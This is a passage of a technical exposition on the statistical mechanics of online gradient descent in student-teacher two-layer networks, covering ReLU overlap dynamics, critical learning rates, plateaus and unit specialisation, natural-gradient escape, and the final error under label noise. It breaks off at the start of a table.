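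$$A=\langle H(\lambda)g(\rho)^2\rangle=\frac{\arccos(-c)+c\sqrt{1-c^2}}{2\pi},\qquad B=\langle g(\lambda)g(\rho)\rangle=\frac{R\arccos(-c)+\sqrt{Q-R^2}}{2\pi}.$$

The equations of motion are therefore

$$\frac{dR}{d\alpha}=\eta\Big(A-\frac R2\Big),\qquad \frac{dQ}{d\alpha}=2\eta\Big(B-\frac Q2\Big)+\eta^2\Big(A-2B+\frac Q2\Big).$$

The terms $A$ in the first equation and $B$ in the second come from the teacher's output, while $-R/2$ and $-Q/2$ come from the student's. The last bracket is the mean squared error on the inputs where the student is active, with the square expanded as $g(\rho)^2-2g(\rho)\lambda+\lambda^2$. The loss also includes the inputs where the student is inactive, and equals $\epsilon_g=\tfrac14(1+Q)-B$.

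Tian (2017), in *An Analytical Formula of Population Gradient for two-layered ReLU network*, works with the weight vectors instead. In the scaling used here, his formula for gradient flow is

$$\frac{dw}{d\alpha}=\frac\eta2(w^*-w)-\frac{\eta}{2\pi}\Big(\theta\,w^*-\frac{|w^*|}{|w|}\sin\theta\;w\Big),$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the vectors. The first term is what a linear unit would do if it saw half of the data, and the second corrects for the inputs on which only one of the two units is active. Taking inner products with $w^*$ and $w$ gives $A-R/2$ and $B-Q/2$, which is a useful check on the integrals.

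### The first steps by hand

Straat and Biehl start from $R=0$ and $Q=0.25$ with $\eta=0.1$. The student's weight vector is then random, half as long as the teacher's and perpendicular to it. Its loss is 0.2329, only slightly below the 0.25 of a student with zero weights.

Euler's method multiplies the current rates by a time step and adds the result to the overlaps. At the start $c=0$, so $A=\tfrac14$ and $B=0.5/(2\pi)=0.0796$. For a time step of 1, the changes are

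$$\Delta R=0.1\times0.25=0.0250,$$

$$\Delta Q=0.2\,(0.0796-0.1250)+0.01\,(0.2500-0.1592+0.1250)=-0.0091+0.0022=-0.0069 .$$

The next row of the table starts from these new values. The last two columns of that row split the change in $Q$ over the following step into the parts linear and quadratic in $\eta$.

| $\alpha$ | $R$ | $Q$ | Loss | Linear part of $\Delta Q$ | Squared part of $\Delta Q$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
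| 0 | 0 | 0.2500 | 0.2329 | −0.0091 | 0.0022 |
| 1 | 0.0250 | 0.2431 | 0.2260 | −0.0073 | 0.0022 |
| 2 | 0.0504 | 0.2379 | 0.2188 | −0.0057 | 0.0022 |
| 3 | 0.0761 | 0.2345 | 0.2116 | −0.0040 | 0.0022 |
| 4 | 0.1023 | 0.2326 | 0.2041 | −0.0024 | 0.0023 |
| 5 | 0.1289 | 0.2324 | 0.1964 | −0.0009 | 0.0023 |

$R$ grows from the first step, but $Q$ shrinks until about $\alpha=5$. The student vector is too long for the direction in which it points. For a fixed direction, the loss is lowest at the length

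$$\sqrt Q=\frac{c\arccos(-c)+\sqrt{1-c^2}}{\pi}.$$

At $c=0$ the best length is $1/\pi\approx0.32$, well below the initial 0.5. A perpendicular student can match only part of the teacher's mean output, and any further length adds variance that is pure error. As the student turns towards the teacher, the best length rises towards 1 and the student starts to grow. The squared term is always positive, so it makes this growth begin slightly earlier. A perpendicular student that began with $Q$ below about 0.14 would grow from the start.

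Straat and Biehl describe both overlaps as increasing. The dip in $Q$ is easy to miss on a plot of the whole run, and Euler steps of size 1 exaggerate it. A more accurate solver gives a minimum of $Q=0.236$ near $\alpha=4.2$, a fall of 6%. Learning is smooth after that. At $\alpha=20$ the overlaps are $R=0.52$ and $Q=0.39$, with a loss of 0.080. At $\alpha=40$ they are 0.82 and 0.70, with a loss of 0.015, and by $\alpha=100$ the loss is below $10^{-4}$.

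### The distance to the teacher

The squared distance between the two weight vectors, divided by $N$, is $D=Q-2R+1$. Combining the two equations gives

$$\frac{dD}{d\alpha}=-\eta(2-\eta)\Big(A-2B+\frac Q2\Big)-2\eta\Big(B-\frac R2\Big).$$

The first bracket is a mean square, and the second is the average of $\lambda|\rho|$ over inputs where the student is active and the teacher is not. Neither can be negative, so for any learning rate up to 2 the distance never increases, wherever the student starts.

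Tian proves that gradient flow reaches the teacher from any start with $D<1$. The random student above starts at $D=1.25$, so the theorem does not cover it at first. The theorem applies by $\alpha=5$, when the distance has fallen to 0.97, from 1.03 at $\alpha=4$ in the table. The condition $D<1$ keeps the student away from the origin, where the gradient is discontinuous.

### The critical learning rate

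At $R=Q=1$ both rates vanish, so a perfect student stays perfect. To see what happens to an almost perfect one, write $R=1+r$ and $Q=1+q$ with small $r$ and $q$. The averages simplify because $A$ differs from $\tfrac12$, and $B$ from $R/2$, only by terms proportional to $\theta^3$, which are negligible for a small angle. This leaves

$$\frac{dr}{d\alpha}=-\frac\eta2\,r,\qquad \frac{dq}{d\alpha}=\eta(1-\eta)\,r+\Big(\frac{\eta^2}{2}-\eta\Big)q .$$

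The matrix of this system is triangular, so its eigenvalues are the diagonal entries $-\eta/2$ and $\eta^2/2-\eta$. The first is negative for every learning rate. The second changes sign at $\eta=2$, which Straat and Biehl therefore call the critical learning rate.

Each eigenvalue belongs to a different kind of mistake. For $-\eta/2$, the eigenvector has $q=2r$: the student points in the right direction but has the wrong length. For $\eta^2/2-\eta$, it has $r=0$, which means that the student has the right overlap with the teacher plus a perpendicular remainder. To first order, a wrong length does not change $D=q-2r$, so only the second eigenvalue appears in

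$$\frac{dD}{d\alpha}=-\eta\Big(1-\frac\eta2\Big)D .$$

Close to the teacher the loss is $D/4$ and decays at the same rate. The rate is greatest at $\eta=1$, where it equals $\tfrac12$, and is symmetric about that point, so a student with $\eta=1.9$ converges as slowly as one with $\eta=0.1$, at a rate of 0.095. The earlier linear unit has twice this rate for any $\eta$ because it learns from all inputs instead of half of them. Its critical learning rate is also 2.

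Exponential decay requires the student to have no more units than the teacher. *Over-Parameterization Exponentially Slows Down Gradient Descent for Learning a Single Neuron* (2023) proves that with one ReLU teacher unit and two or more student units, the loss under gradient descent falls as $t^{-3}$.

Without the squared term, the eigenvalues would be $-\eta/2$ and $-\eta$, and $D$ would decay at rate $\eta$ however large the learning rate. The equations would therefore miss the instability, as they do for the linear unit. Solving them numerically with too long a time step can disguise this error. Euler's method with a time step of 1 makes even these truncated equations blow up above $\eta=2$, the correct threshold, but this blow-up is an artifact of the solver, since a time step of one half moves it to $\eta=4$. The true threshold does not depend on the solver's time step once that step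 is short enough.

Just above $\eta=2$ the student fails to learn the teacher, but its weights stay bounded because the $\theta^3$ terms that the linearisation neglects pull it back once the angle is large enough. Setting both rates to zero gives, at $\eta=2.1$, a stable state with $R=0.99$, $Q=1.15$ and a permanent loss of 0.042. Such states exist only up to $\eta\approx2.25$. At higher learning rates the equations have no steady state except the unstable one where the student matches the teacher, and $Q$ grows indefinitely.

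### Why the average loss does not reveal the limit

The limit of 2 on $\eta$ comes entirely from taking one example at a time. Near the teacher, the average loss has curvature $1/(2N)$ in every direction, so deterministic gradient descent on the average loss would be stable up to $\eta=4N$, or 3,136 at $N=784$.

Andreyev and Beneventano (2024), in *Edge of Stochastic Stability*, propose a criterion that captures this difference. They measure the curvature of each batch's loss along that batch's gradient, then average it with weights proportional to the squared gradient. They call this average batch sharpness and compare it with $2/\eta$. In their image classifiers, batch sharpness rises during training and then hovers around $2/\eta$, while the largest curvature of the full loss settles at a lower value. For the single ReLU unit and one example per step, the curvature along the gradient is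 $|x|^2/N$, which is close to 1, so the criterion gives $\eta=2$. Batch sharpness cannot rise during training here, because it depends only on the length of the input.

At finite $N$ the threshold is slightly lower. Valeyre (2026), in *Critical step size of stochastic gradient descent for a linear neuron*, solves the mean squared errors of a linear unit exactly. In the units used here, his critical learning rate is

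$$\eta_c=\frac{2N}{N+2},$$

which is 1.995 for $N=784$ and 1.67 for $N=10$. Learning is fastest at half this value. The same formula applies to a nearly perfect ReLU unit, because restricting the inputs to the active half-space halves both the linear and the squared term. The correction is the factor $1+2/N$ already found for the linear unit's squared term. For a linear unit with inputs of $\pm1$, whose length is always $\sqrt N$, Valeyre's result gives exactly 2 at every $N$.

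Larger batches raise the largest stable learning rate. *Exact Mean Square Linear Stability Analysis for SGD* proves that near minima where the network fits all the data, reducing the batch size cannot raise this limit. For a linear unit and batches of $B$ examples, Valeyre's formula becomes $\eta_c=2NB/(N+B+1)$, which is about $2B$ when $B$ is much smaller than $N$. The larger steps do not save data, because at the best learning rate for each batch size, the progress per example is proportional to $1/(N+B+1)$, which is highest for $B=1$.

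### Running the equations beside a network

The pseudocode below advances the equations by $1/N$ for each example the network trains on, so the equations and the network have the same training time. It starts the student exactly perpendicular to the teacher so that the two curves begin at the same point.

```text
N = 784;  eta = 0.1;  alpha_max = 100

# teacher with T = 1; student with R = 0 and Q = 0.25
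u = normal(N);  u = u * sqrt(N) / norm(u)
w = normal(N);  w = w - (dot(w,u)/N) * u
w = w * 0.5 * sqrt(N) / norm(w)
R = 0;  Q = 0.25

for step = 0 to alpha_max*N - 1:

    # averages for the current overlaps
    s   = sqrt(max(Q - R*R, 0))
    phi = atan2(s, -R)                  # arccos(-c)
    A   = (phi + R*s/Q) / (2*pi)
    B   = (R*phi + s) / (2*pi)

    if step is a multiple of N:
        print step/N, R, Q, (1+Q)/4 - B       # theory
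        print dot(w,u)/N, dot(w,w)/N          # network

    # equations: one Euler step of size 1/N
    dR = eta*(A - R/2)
    dQ = 2*eta*(B - Q/2) + eta^2*(A - 2*B + Q/2)
    R  = R + dR/N;  Q = Q + dQ/N

    # network: one new example
    x   = normal(N)
    lam = dot(w,x)/sqrt(N);  rho = dot(u,x)/sqrt(N)
    e   = max(rho,0) - max(lam,0)
    if lam > 0:  w = w + eta/sqrt(N) * e * x
```

The formula for the loss gives the network's exact generalisation error from its two measured overlaps, so no test set is needed. Straat and Biehl made this comparison at $N=1000$. For larger networks with error-function units, ICLR Blogposts provide code that works the same way, with matrices in place of $R$ and $Q$.

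Three changes to the pseudocode reproduce the results above. Setting `eta` to 1 gives the fastest final decay. Setting it to 2.1 leaves the theoretical loss near 0.042. Deleting the `eta^2` term at that learning rate makes the theoretical loss fall to zero, although the network keeps making errors.

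## The plateau and the specialisation of hidden units

A single hidden unit learns smoothly. With several units, each student unit must come to imitate a different teacher unit, and most of the training time usually passes before this happens. Saad and Solla's example with $K=M=3$ and $\eta=0.1$ shows why. Both networks are soft committee machines with error-function units, the labels have no noise, and the teacher vectors are perpendicular with $T_{nn}=1$. The squared lengths of the student vectors start at random values between 0 and 0.5, and all other overlaps start below $10^{-12}$.

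At first each overlap $R_{in}$ grows at the rate $(2\eta/\pi)/\sqrt{2(1+Q_{ii})}$, which is about $0.4\eta$ for $Q_{ii}=0.25$. The rate is the same for every teacher unit $n$, so each student vector turns towards all three teacher vectors at once. The loss drops from about 0.7 to about 0.02 and then stays there for a long time.

### The symmetric state

On the plateau, all student units do nearly the same thing. In the limit of small learning rates, their vectors coincide and point along the sum of the teacher vectors, $w_i=R\sum_n w^*_n$. The angle to each teacher vector then has the cosine $1/\sqrt K$, which makes it 55° for $K=3$. All entries of $Q$ are equal to $KR^2$, and only the length remains to be found. Setting the derivative of the loss with respect to $R$ to zero gives

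$$KR\sqrt{2(1+Q)-R^2}=\sqrt{1+2Q}.$$

Squaring this and inserting $R^2=Q/K$ leads to $\big[(2K-1)Q-1\big](Q+1)=0$, so

$$Q_{ik}=\frac{1}{2K-1},\qquad R_{in}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{K(2K-1)}},\qquad \epsilon_g=\frac K\pi\Big[\frac\pi6-K\arcsin\frac1{2K}\Big].$$

These are Saad and Solla's values. The last column of the table gives the time constant of the escape, derived below.

| $K=M$ | $Q_{ik}$ | $R_{in}$ | Loss | Time constant |
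|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.333 | 0.408 | 0.0116 | $15.2/\eta$ |
| 3 | 0.200 | 0.258 | 0.0203 | $21.7/\eta$ |
| 10 | 0.053 | 0.073 | 0.0745 | $65.9/\eta$ |

The plateau is low compared with the loss of a student that always outputs zero, which is $K/6$, or 0.5 for $K=3$. This is because about 95% of the mean square of an error-function unit comes from the linear term of its Hermite expansion, and the linear part of the teacher's output depends only on the sum of the teacher vectors. Student units that all point along this sum can reproduce the linear part. They miss most of the remaining 5%, and to learn it they have to become different from one another.

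### The escape

The symmetric state is a stationary point but not a minimum. To see how the student leaves it, shift each student vector by a small amount $d_i$ such that the shifts add up to zero. To first order the student's output does not change, because identical units respond identically and the shifts cancel. The error $e$ therefore stays the same, and in the equation for $R_{in}$ only the factor $g'(\lambda_i)$ changes. Let $r_{in}$ be the change in $R_{in}$, and suppose that the changes also add up to zero over the teacher units. Two integrations by parts then remove every term except one:

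$$\frac{dr_{in}}{d\alpha}=\eta\,\langle g''(\lambda)\,g''(\rho_n)\rangle\,r_{in}.$$

For the error function, the average is the derivative of $J_2$ with respect to the covariance of its arguments:

$$\langle g''(\lambda)g''(\rho_n)\rangle=\frac2\pi\,\frac{R}{\big[2(1+Q)-R^2\big]^{3/2}}.$$

It is positive, so the shifts grow exponentially. Inserting the symmetric values gives the time constant

$$\tau=\frac{\pi}{2K\eta}\,(2K-1)^{1/2}(2K+1)^{3/2}.$$

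Saad and Solla write the same expression without $\eta$, so their time constant is in units of $1/\eta$. For $K=3$ it is 21.7 in these units, or 217 at $\eta=0.1$. For many hidden units, the time constant approaches $2\pi K/\eta$.

If all student units behave alike, there is only one unstable direction. It raises the overlap of each student unit with one teacher unit by $r$ and lowers its overlap with each of the others by $r/(K-1)$. The student–student overlaps do not change at first order in $r$ and separate only later. The loss is also unchanged at first order, so the start of specialisation is almost invisible in the learning curve. For $K=3$, the loss falls by about $0.10\,r^2$ and is only about 1% lower by the time the leading overlap has risen from 0.26 to 0.31.

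Once specialisation is well under way, the loss falls quickly. The dominant overlaps grow towards 1, the others decay to 0, and the final approach is exponential. Linearising the equations around the perfect student gives a decay rate of $0.087\eta$ for $K=3$ at small learning rates, so at $\eta=0.1$ the loss shrinks by a factor of $e$ about every 115 units of training time.

All units specialise together here because all teacher vectors have the same length. If the lengths differ, Saad and Solla find a series of escapes from the plateau, ordered by how much each teacher unit contributes to the output.

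### Why the plateau lengthens with the input dimension

Exponential growth needs something to start from. In a student with random initial weights, the differences between the overlaps are of order $1/\sqrt N$. The escape is complete when they reach the size of $R$ itself, so the plateau lasts for roughly

$$\alpha\approx\tau\ln\big(R\sqrt N\big)=\frac\tau2\ln N+\tau\ln R .$$

The estimate ignores changes in these differences during the initial fall, which shift the result by a constant. For $K=3$ and $\eta=0.1$, it gives a plateau length of $\alpha\approx455$ (about 455,000 examples) at $N=1{,}000$ and $\alpha\approx1{,}200$ (about 1.2 billion examples) at $N=1{,}000{,}000$. Each tenfold increase in $N$ adds about 250 to $\alpha$.

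Saad and Solla's starting overlaps of up to $10^{-12}$ would be expected in a network with $10^{24}$ inputs. The formula then gives a plateau length of about 5,700, so the plateau in their example is longer than in any realistic network. The logarithm also makes the timing of a single run depend on its random start, which matters for comparisons with simulations.

### The learning rate

Since the time constant is proportional to $1/\eta$, a larger learning rate shortens the plateau. It also raises it. The random walk perpendicular to the teacher vectors, described earlier, makes the squared lengths exceed the other student–student overlaps by a gap $\Delta$. To first order in the gap, with the other overlaps at their symmetric values, Saad and Solla find

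$$\epsilon_g=\frac K\pi\Big[\frac\pi6-K\arcsin\frac1{2K}+\sqrt{\frac{2K-1}{2K+1}}\;\Delta\Big],$$

which is $0.0203+0.81\Delta$ for $K=3$. A gap of 0.025 would double the height of the plateau. The formula assumes that the perpendicular parts of different units are uncorrelated, since parts that cancel in the sum of the student vectors would not raise the loss at first order. One sentence in their paper has the plateau rising as the learning rate decreases, but their formula and their observation that $\Delta$ grows with $\eta$ imply the opposite.

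Above a certain learning rate the perfect student becomes unstable. Saad and Solla give the limit for large $K$ as

$$\eta_{\max}=\frac\pi K\,\frac{75-42\sqrt3}{25\sqrt3-42}=\frac{\sqrt3\,\pi}{K}.$$

The simpler form on the right is exact, and the criterion from the previous section explains it. Near the perfect student, the loss of a single example has curvature $\sum_i g'(\lambda_i)^2|x|^2/N$ along its gradient. With many hidden units, this curvature is close to its mean, $2K/(\pi\sqrt3)$, and dividing 2 by the mean gives $\sqrt3\,\pi/K$.

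The formula gives somewhat too high a value for small networks. For $K=3$ it gives 1.81, whereas solving the linearised equations without the large-$K$ approximation gives 1.62. For $K=1$ the two values are 5.44 and 4.06. Final convergence for $K=3$ is fastest at $\eta\approx0.92$, where the loss decays at a rate of 0.08.

In large networks, the plateau limits the learning rate more strictly than the final stage does. Rattray and Saad, in *Analysis of Natural Gradient Descent for Multilayer Neural Networks*, computed the learning rates that reduce the loss most over a fixed period. On the plateau, these were close to the value above which the student vectors grow without bound. For gradient descent, the best learning rate falls as $K^{-5/3}$ on the plateau, compared with $1/K$ in the final stage. Together with the time constant $2\pi K/\eta$, this gives an escape time proportional to $K^{8/3}$,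 the scaling law that Rattray and Saad quote. Going from 3 to 10 hidden units makes the plateau about 25 times as long, even with the best learning rate for each network.

### ReLU units

ReLU networks also have a plateau, but their hidden units do not coincide on it. Straat and Biehl solved the small-learning-rate equations for $K=M=2$ and found a plateau where all four student–teacher overlaps are about 0.52. Solving for the stationary point also gives squared lengths of 0.72 for the student vectors and an overlap $Q_{12}$ of 0.38, so the angle between them is 58°. Each student vector has a component perpendicular to both teacher vectors, and these two components point in opposite directions. The loss on the plateau is 0.074.

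If both vectors pointed exactly along the bisector of the teacher vectors, the student would again be at a stationary point, but with a loss of 0.089. Two ReLU units in this position move apart in any perpendicular direction, even one unrelated to the teacher. For error-function units, such a separation neither grows nor shrinks at first order.

Straat and Biehl report one positive eigenvalue, 0.24, whose direction raises $R_{11}$ and $R_{22}$ and lowers $R_{12}$ and $R_{21}$ by the same amount. It agrees with the average $\langle g''(\lambda)g''(\rho_n)\rangle$ that governs the escape of error-function units. For ReLU, $g''$ is a delta function, so the average is the probability density of $\lambda$ and $\rho_n$ at zero:

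$$\frac{1}{2\pi\sqrt{Q_{ii}-R_{in}^2}}\approx0.24 .$$

The eigenvalue is therefore proportional to $\eta$, and the time constant is $4.2/\eta$, compared with $15.2/\eta$ for two error-function units. Part of this difference comes from scale, because multiplying an activation function by a constant changes the speed of learning. Scale does not explain why the average depends differently on the overlap $R$. For the error function the average is proportional to $R$, which is small in large networks, whereas for ReLU it is positive even at zero overlap.

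These results are for small learning rates. Citton, Richert and Biehl (2025), in *The Role of the Learning Rate in Layered Neural Networks with ReLU Activation Function*, added the squared term for two student units and perpendicular teacher vectors with $T_{11}=1$ and $T_{22}=2$. They evaluated $I_4$ with a Hermite series up to order ten, although the closed forms given earlier are enough for this case. At $\eta=1$, the solution matched the average of ten simulated runs with 1,000 inputs.

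As the learning rate increased, the plateau became shorter and higher, as it does for the error function. Above $\eta\approx1.22$ the loss rose for part of the training. The stationary point behind the plateau disappeared at about 1.2545, and above about 1.2575 the weights grew without limit. Linearising the equations around the perfect student gives almost the same threshold, $3-\sqrt3\approx1.27$, whatever the lengths of the teacher vectors.

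### Shortening the plateau

*Natural Gradient Works Efficiently in Learning* (Amari, 1998) suggested that a different update rule might remove plateaus. Natural gradient descent multiplies the gradient by the inverse of the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly a small change in the weights affects the network's output. The rule therefore takes larger steps in directions that hardly change the output. Moving two nearly identical units apart hardly changes it, so the rule is well suited to the symmetric state.

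Inoue and colleagues worked this out for two error-function units and two teacher vectors of length one at an angle $\kappa$. For small learning rates, the angle $\omega$ between the student vectors changes near the symmetric state as

$$\frac{d\omega}{d\alpha}\propto\eta\,\omega\sin^2\kappa\ \ \text{(gradient descent)},\qquad \frac{d\omega}{d\alpha}=\frac{2\eta}{\omega}\tan^2\frac\kappa2\ \ \text{(natural gradient)}.$$

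Two student vectors that are close together separate slowly under gradient descent, but under the natural gradient they separate faster the closer they are. For perpendicular teacher vectors, the second equation gives $\omega^2=\omega_0^2+4\eta\alpha$, where $\omega_0$ is the initial angle, so the escape time is finite even when $\omega_0=0$ and does not grow with $\ln N$. The angle between the teacher vectors also matters less under the natural gradient. With gradient descent, reducing this angle from 90° to 30° lengthens the time constant from $15/\eta$ to $65/\eta$. In Inoue and colleagues' solutions, the natural gradient had almost no plateau at any angle, and their simulations with 1,000 inputs agreed.

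The advantage is smaller at practical learning rates. Rattray and Saad confirmed that the plateau disappears in the limit of small learning rates, but at a fixed rate of 0.05 it returned, and its length again grew with the logarithm of $N$. With the best learning rate for each method, the natural gradient needed a time proportional to $K^2$ instead of $K^{8/3}$. This is a substantial gain for large networks, but plateaus remain. Both analyses also assume that the Fisher matrix is known exactly. Computing this matrix requires knowing the input distribution, and it has no inverse at the symmetric state.

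In *Functional optimization of online algorithms in multilayer neural networks*, Vicente and Caticha (1997) looked for the update that most reduces the generalisation error at each step. Their rule replaces the usual error signal with one that uses the best estimate of the teacher's pre-activations, given the label and the student's pre-activations. In simulations with 5,000 inputs and $K=M=2$, the plateau was much shorter than with gradient descent. The student vectors grew longer and their overlap became negative, which amplified the small initial differences.

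This rule is more a benchmark than a practical method, because it needs the student–teacher overlaps, which are not available to a learner. The best single step is also not always part of the best path. Vicente and Caticha point out that early in training the fastest progress comes from using both units as one, and a student that did this exactly would never leave the plateau. Rattray and Saad found that the natural gradient performs about as well as this rule for $K=M=2$ and requires no knowledge of the teacher.

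### Specialisation as a phase transition

A separate branch of the theory uses the same overlaps but does not follow training over time. It considers all students of a given size and a fixed set of $P$ training examples, and gives each student a probability proportional to $e^{-\beta E}$, where $E$ is its total training error and $\beta$ is an inverse temperature. At high temperature the training error matters little, and at zero temperature only the students with the lowest training error count. The aim is to find how many examples a typical student needs before its units specialise. The student vectors have a fixed length of one, and the relevant measure of data is $P/(KN)$, the number of examples per weight.

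Oostwal and colleagues compared sigmoidal and ReLU units at high temperature, where the result depends only on $a=\beta P/(KN)$. For two sigmoidal units, specialisation begins continuously at $a\approx23.7$, as a hidden unit's overlap with one teacher unit rises gradually above its overlap with the other. With three or more, specialisation is abrupt. For $K=5$, a specialised state appears at $a\approx44.3$ and becomes more probable than the unspecialised state at 46.6, where the error jumps. The unspecialised state remains stable against small changes up to 62.8. Biehl, Schlösser and Ahr had already found this difference between two units and three or more in *Phase transitions in soft-committee machines* (1998).

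For ReLU the transition is continuous for any number of units. It occurs at 6.1 for $K=2$, 6.2 for $K=10$ and $2\pi$ for very large $K$. Oostwal and colleagues warn against comparing these thresholds with those for sigmoidal units, because thresholds depend on the scale of the activation function.

The Hermite expansion explains the difference. Suppose that $K$ is large and each student unit has a small overlap $R$ with its own teacher unit. Far fewer weight vectors have this overlap than have none, which lowers the logarithm of their number by $R^2/2$ per unit. The linear term of the activation does not offset this reduction, because unspecialised students already reproduce it. The quadratic term of ReLU reduces the error, which contributes $aR^2/(4\pi)$ in the opposite direction. Both quantities are proportional to $R^2$, so the second is larger as soon as $a>2\pi$, however small $R$ is.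 The error function has no quadratic term, so the contribution from the reduced error starts at order $R^3$. For small $R$ this is always less than $R^2/2$, and specialisation requires a jump to a large overlap. With only two units, swapping them reverses the sign of the specialisation, which rules out a cubic term.

Beyond the transition, ReLU students can also reach a low error in a second state, where a student unit points away from its teacher unit and the other units together supply the missing linear part. This is possible because $\max(0,x)=x+\max(0,-x)$. Oostwal and colleagues find that this state has nearly the same error as the correctly specialised one, and that the errors are exactly equal in the limit of infinitely many hidden units. They saw both states in simulations with $N=50$ and $K=4$, at a temperature well below the range where the theory applies.

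Ahr, Biehl and Urbanczik, in *Statistical Physics and Practical Training of Soft-Committee Machines*, removed the restriction to high temperatures for large networks of error-function units. They used the replica method, a standard but not fully rigorous technique for averaging over random training sets. The transition is still abrupt, and at zero temperature it leads directly to perfect generalisation at one example per weight. Afanah and Rosenow (2026), in *Continuous Specialization Transition in the Soft Committee Machine with ReLU Activation*, did the same for ReLU and found a continuous transition at every temperature, at

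$$\frac{P}{KN}=\frac{2\pi}{\beta}+\frac{\pi-2}{2}.$$

The calculation reproduces $a=2\pi$ at high temperature and gives 0.57 examples per weight at zero temperature. It assumes that all hidden units behave alike, so it cannot describe units that specialise one after another. Afanah and Rosenow also did not check whether their solution is stable against more complicated ones.

Ahr and colleagues tested how far such results apply to ordinary training. They ran stochastic gradient descent on a fixed training set with $N=150$, $K=10$ and five examples per weight, and recorded the training and generalisation errors on each plateau. For learning rates below about 2, most of these pairs of errors lay close to the predicted curves for specialised and unspecialised students. The theory predicts the errors on the plateaus, but not how long a student stays there or the dataset size at which it starts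 to specialise under gradient descent.

In the theory of online learning, the unspecialised state is always unstable, because new examples keep arriving and even a tiny difference between the units eventually grows. In the theory of learning from a fixed training set, the unspecialised state of a very large sigmoidal network remains stable at any fixed number of examples per weight.

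## Where training ends: extra hidden units, label noise and ReLU local minima

Training ends when the overlaps reach a fixed point of the equations of motion. A student with at least as many units as its teacher can in principle reach zero error. But label noise leaves a permanent error at any fixed learning rate, and local minima trap many ReLU students even when the labels are clean.

### Reducing the equations by symmetry

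A student with $K=5$ units and a teacher with $M=2$ have 25 distinct changing overlaps, too many to find a steady state by hand. Goldt and colleagues reduce the number by symmetry. If the teacher vectors are perpendicular and equally long, renumbering the units changes nothing, so it makes sense to look for fixed points where all units of the same kind have the same overlaps. An error-function student with fixed output weights ends with $M$ specialised units and $L=K-M$ spare ones. Eight numbers then describe it for any $K\ge M$:

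| | Specialised units | Spare units |
|---|---|---|
| Squared length | $Q$ | $E$ |
| Overlap with others of the same kind | $C$ | $F$ |
| Overlap with own teacher unit | $R$ | none |
| Overlap with other teacher units | $S$ | $U$ |

The eighth number, $D$, is the overlap between a specialised and a spare unit. A student that starts with this symmetry keeps it, so the eight equations are closed. Their fixed points are therefore also fixed points of the full system. The eight equations cannot show whether a disturbance that breaks the symmetry would grow, so Goldt and colleagues chose the form of the solution by looking at numerical solutions of the full equations.

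Without label noise, the student reaches $Q=R=1$ with the other six numbers at zero. Noise of variance $\sigma^2$ shifts this point slightly. Expanding the eight equations to first order in $\sigma^2$ and then in the learning rate gives the final error

$$\epsilon_g^*\approx\frac{\sigma^2\eta}{2\pi}\left(L+\frac{M}{\sqrt3}\right).$$

### What each hidden unit adds to the error

Goldt and colleagues simulated a student with $K=5$, $M=2$, $\eta=0.05$ and $\sigma=0.01$, which gives a prefactor of $7.96\times10^{-7}$. The three spare units contribute $2.39\times10^{-6}$ to the error and the two specialised units $0.92\times10^{-6}$, for a total of $3.3\times10^{-6}$. This is 3.6 times the error of a student with only two units, which would have just the second contribution. Higher-order terms in $\eta$ raise the total by several per cent.

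The two kinds of unit contribute differently because of the slope of the activation function. Let $D_{ik}$ now be the overlap between the deviations of student vectors $i$ and $k$ from their noise-free final values. Near the final state, gradient descent pulls these deviations back while label noise feeds them:

$$\frac{dD}{d\alpha}=-\eta(AD+DA)+\eta^2\sigma^2A,\qquad A_{ik}=v_iv_k\langle g'(\lambda_i)g'(\lambda_k)\rangle .$$

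The same matrix $A$ appears in both terms, so they balance when $D$ is $\eta\sigma^2/2$ times the identity. The loss is half the trace of $AD$, which gives

$$\epsilon_g^*\approx\frac{\eta\sigma^2}{4}\sum_i v_i^2\,\langle g'(\lambda_i)^2\rangle .$$

If several spare units have weight vectors near zero, they all receive the same random updates and only their sum fluctuates, but the loss stays the same.

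For the error function, $\langle g'(\lambda)^2\rangle$ is $2/\pi$ for a unit with a zero vector and $2/(\pi\sqrt3)$ for one that matches a teacher vector of unit self-overlap. These values reproduce the formula above. A spare unit operates where the error function is steepest, so it passes on more noise than a unit that has learned a teacher vector. Goldt and colleagues reach the same interpretation by solving the case $K=M=1$ for teacher vectors of any length.

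In a linear network $g'=1$, so every unit adds $\eta\sigma^2/4$. Goldt and colleagues' more complete result for linear students is

$$\epsilon_g^*=\frac{\eta\sigma^2K}{4-2\eta K}.$$

This is the earlier result for one linear unit with $\eta$ replaced by $\eta K$, since all $K$ units take the same step. One unit is best for a teacher of any size, because extra units do not let the student represent more functions. For ReLU, $\langle g'^2\rangle=\tfrac12$ and each unit adds $\eta\sigma^2/8$. Goldt and colleagues had no formula for this case, but in their simulations the error of ReLU students grew in proportion to $\eta$, $\sigma^2$ and $L$.

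A lower learning rate reduces the error, but training then takes more examples. Even with $\eta=1/K$, the predicted error of error-function students rises with $L$ before it levels off, because spare units make up a growing share of the network. Weight decay did not improve the final error in any of the experiments. At the other extreme, the full result for $K=M$ diverges at

$$\eta=\frac{\sqrt3\,\pi}{M+3/\sqrt5-1},$$

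which is 4.06 for one unit and 1.63 for three. These values agree to within 1% with the learning rates at which the perfect student becomes unstable.

### Training both layers

The result changes when the output weights learn too. In a simulation by Goldt and colleagues with $K=5$, $M=2$ and error-function units, no unit stayed spare. Two student units aligned with the first teacher unit and three with the second, and the output weights in each group added up to roughly the teacher's output weight $v^*$. The student thus averages several noisy copies of each teacher unit. For $M=1$ and a small learning rate, the final error is

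$$\epsilon_g^*=\frac{\eta\,(\sigma v^*)^2}{2\sqrt3\,\pi K},$$

so every additional unit now reduces the error. The sum over $v_i^2$ explains why. When $K$ units share one teacher unit equally, each has the output weight $v^*/K$, and the squares add up to $v^{*2}/K$. The output weights contribute no error of their own in the limit of large $N$, because their random changes add up to only about $1/\sqrt N$.

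Training does not always find this solution. Large students can remain for a long time on a plateau where their units are unevenly distributed among the teacher units. The loss there is only slightly higher than at this solution, so the gradient that would move a unit to another group is weak.

For linear and ReLU students, Goldt and colleagues found that training both layers makes the error independent of $K$. They suspect this is because such units do not specialise. A conservation law gives a more direct explanation. Since $g'(x)x=g(x)$ for both activations, gradient flow with equal learning rates keeps $v_i^2-Q_{ii}$ constant for every unit. A student that starts with small weights therefore ends with $v_i^2\approx Q_{ii}$. For ReLU, the products $v_i\sqrt{Q_{ii}}$ in each group must add up to the teacher's output weight, so $\sum_i v_i^2=Mv^*$ whatever the value of $K$.

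The table lists the final error divided by $\eta\sigma^2$ for each case with $M=2$ and teacher output weights of 1, using the general formula for small learning rates.

| Activation | Trained layers | $K=2$ | $K=5$ |
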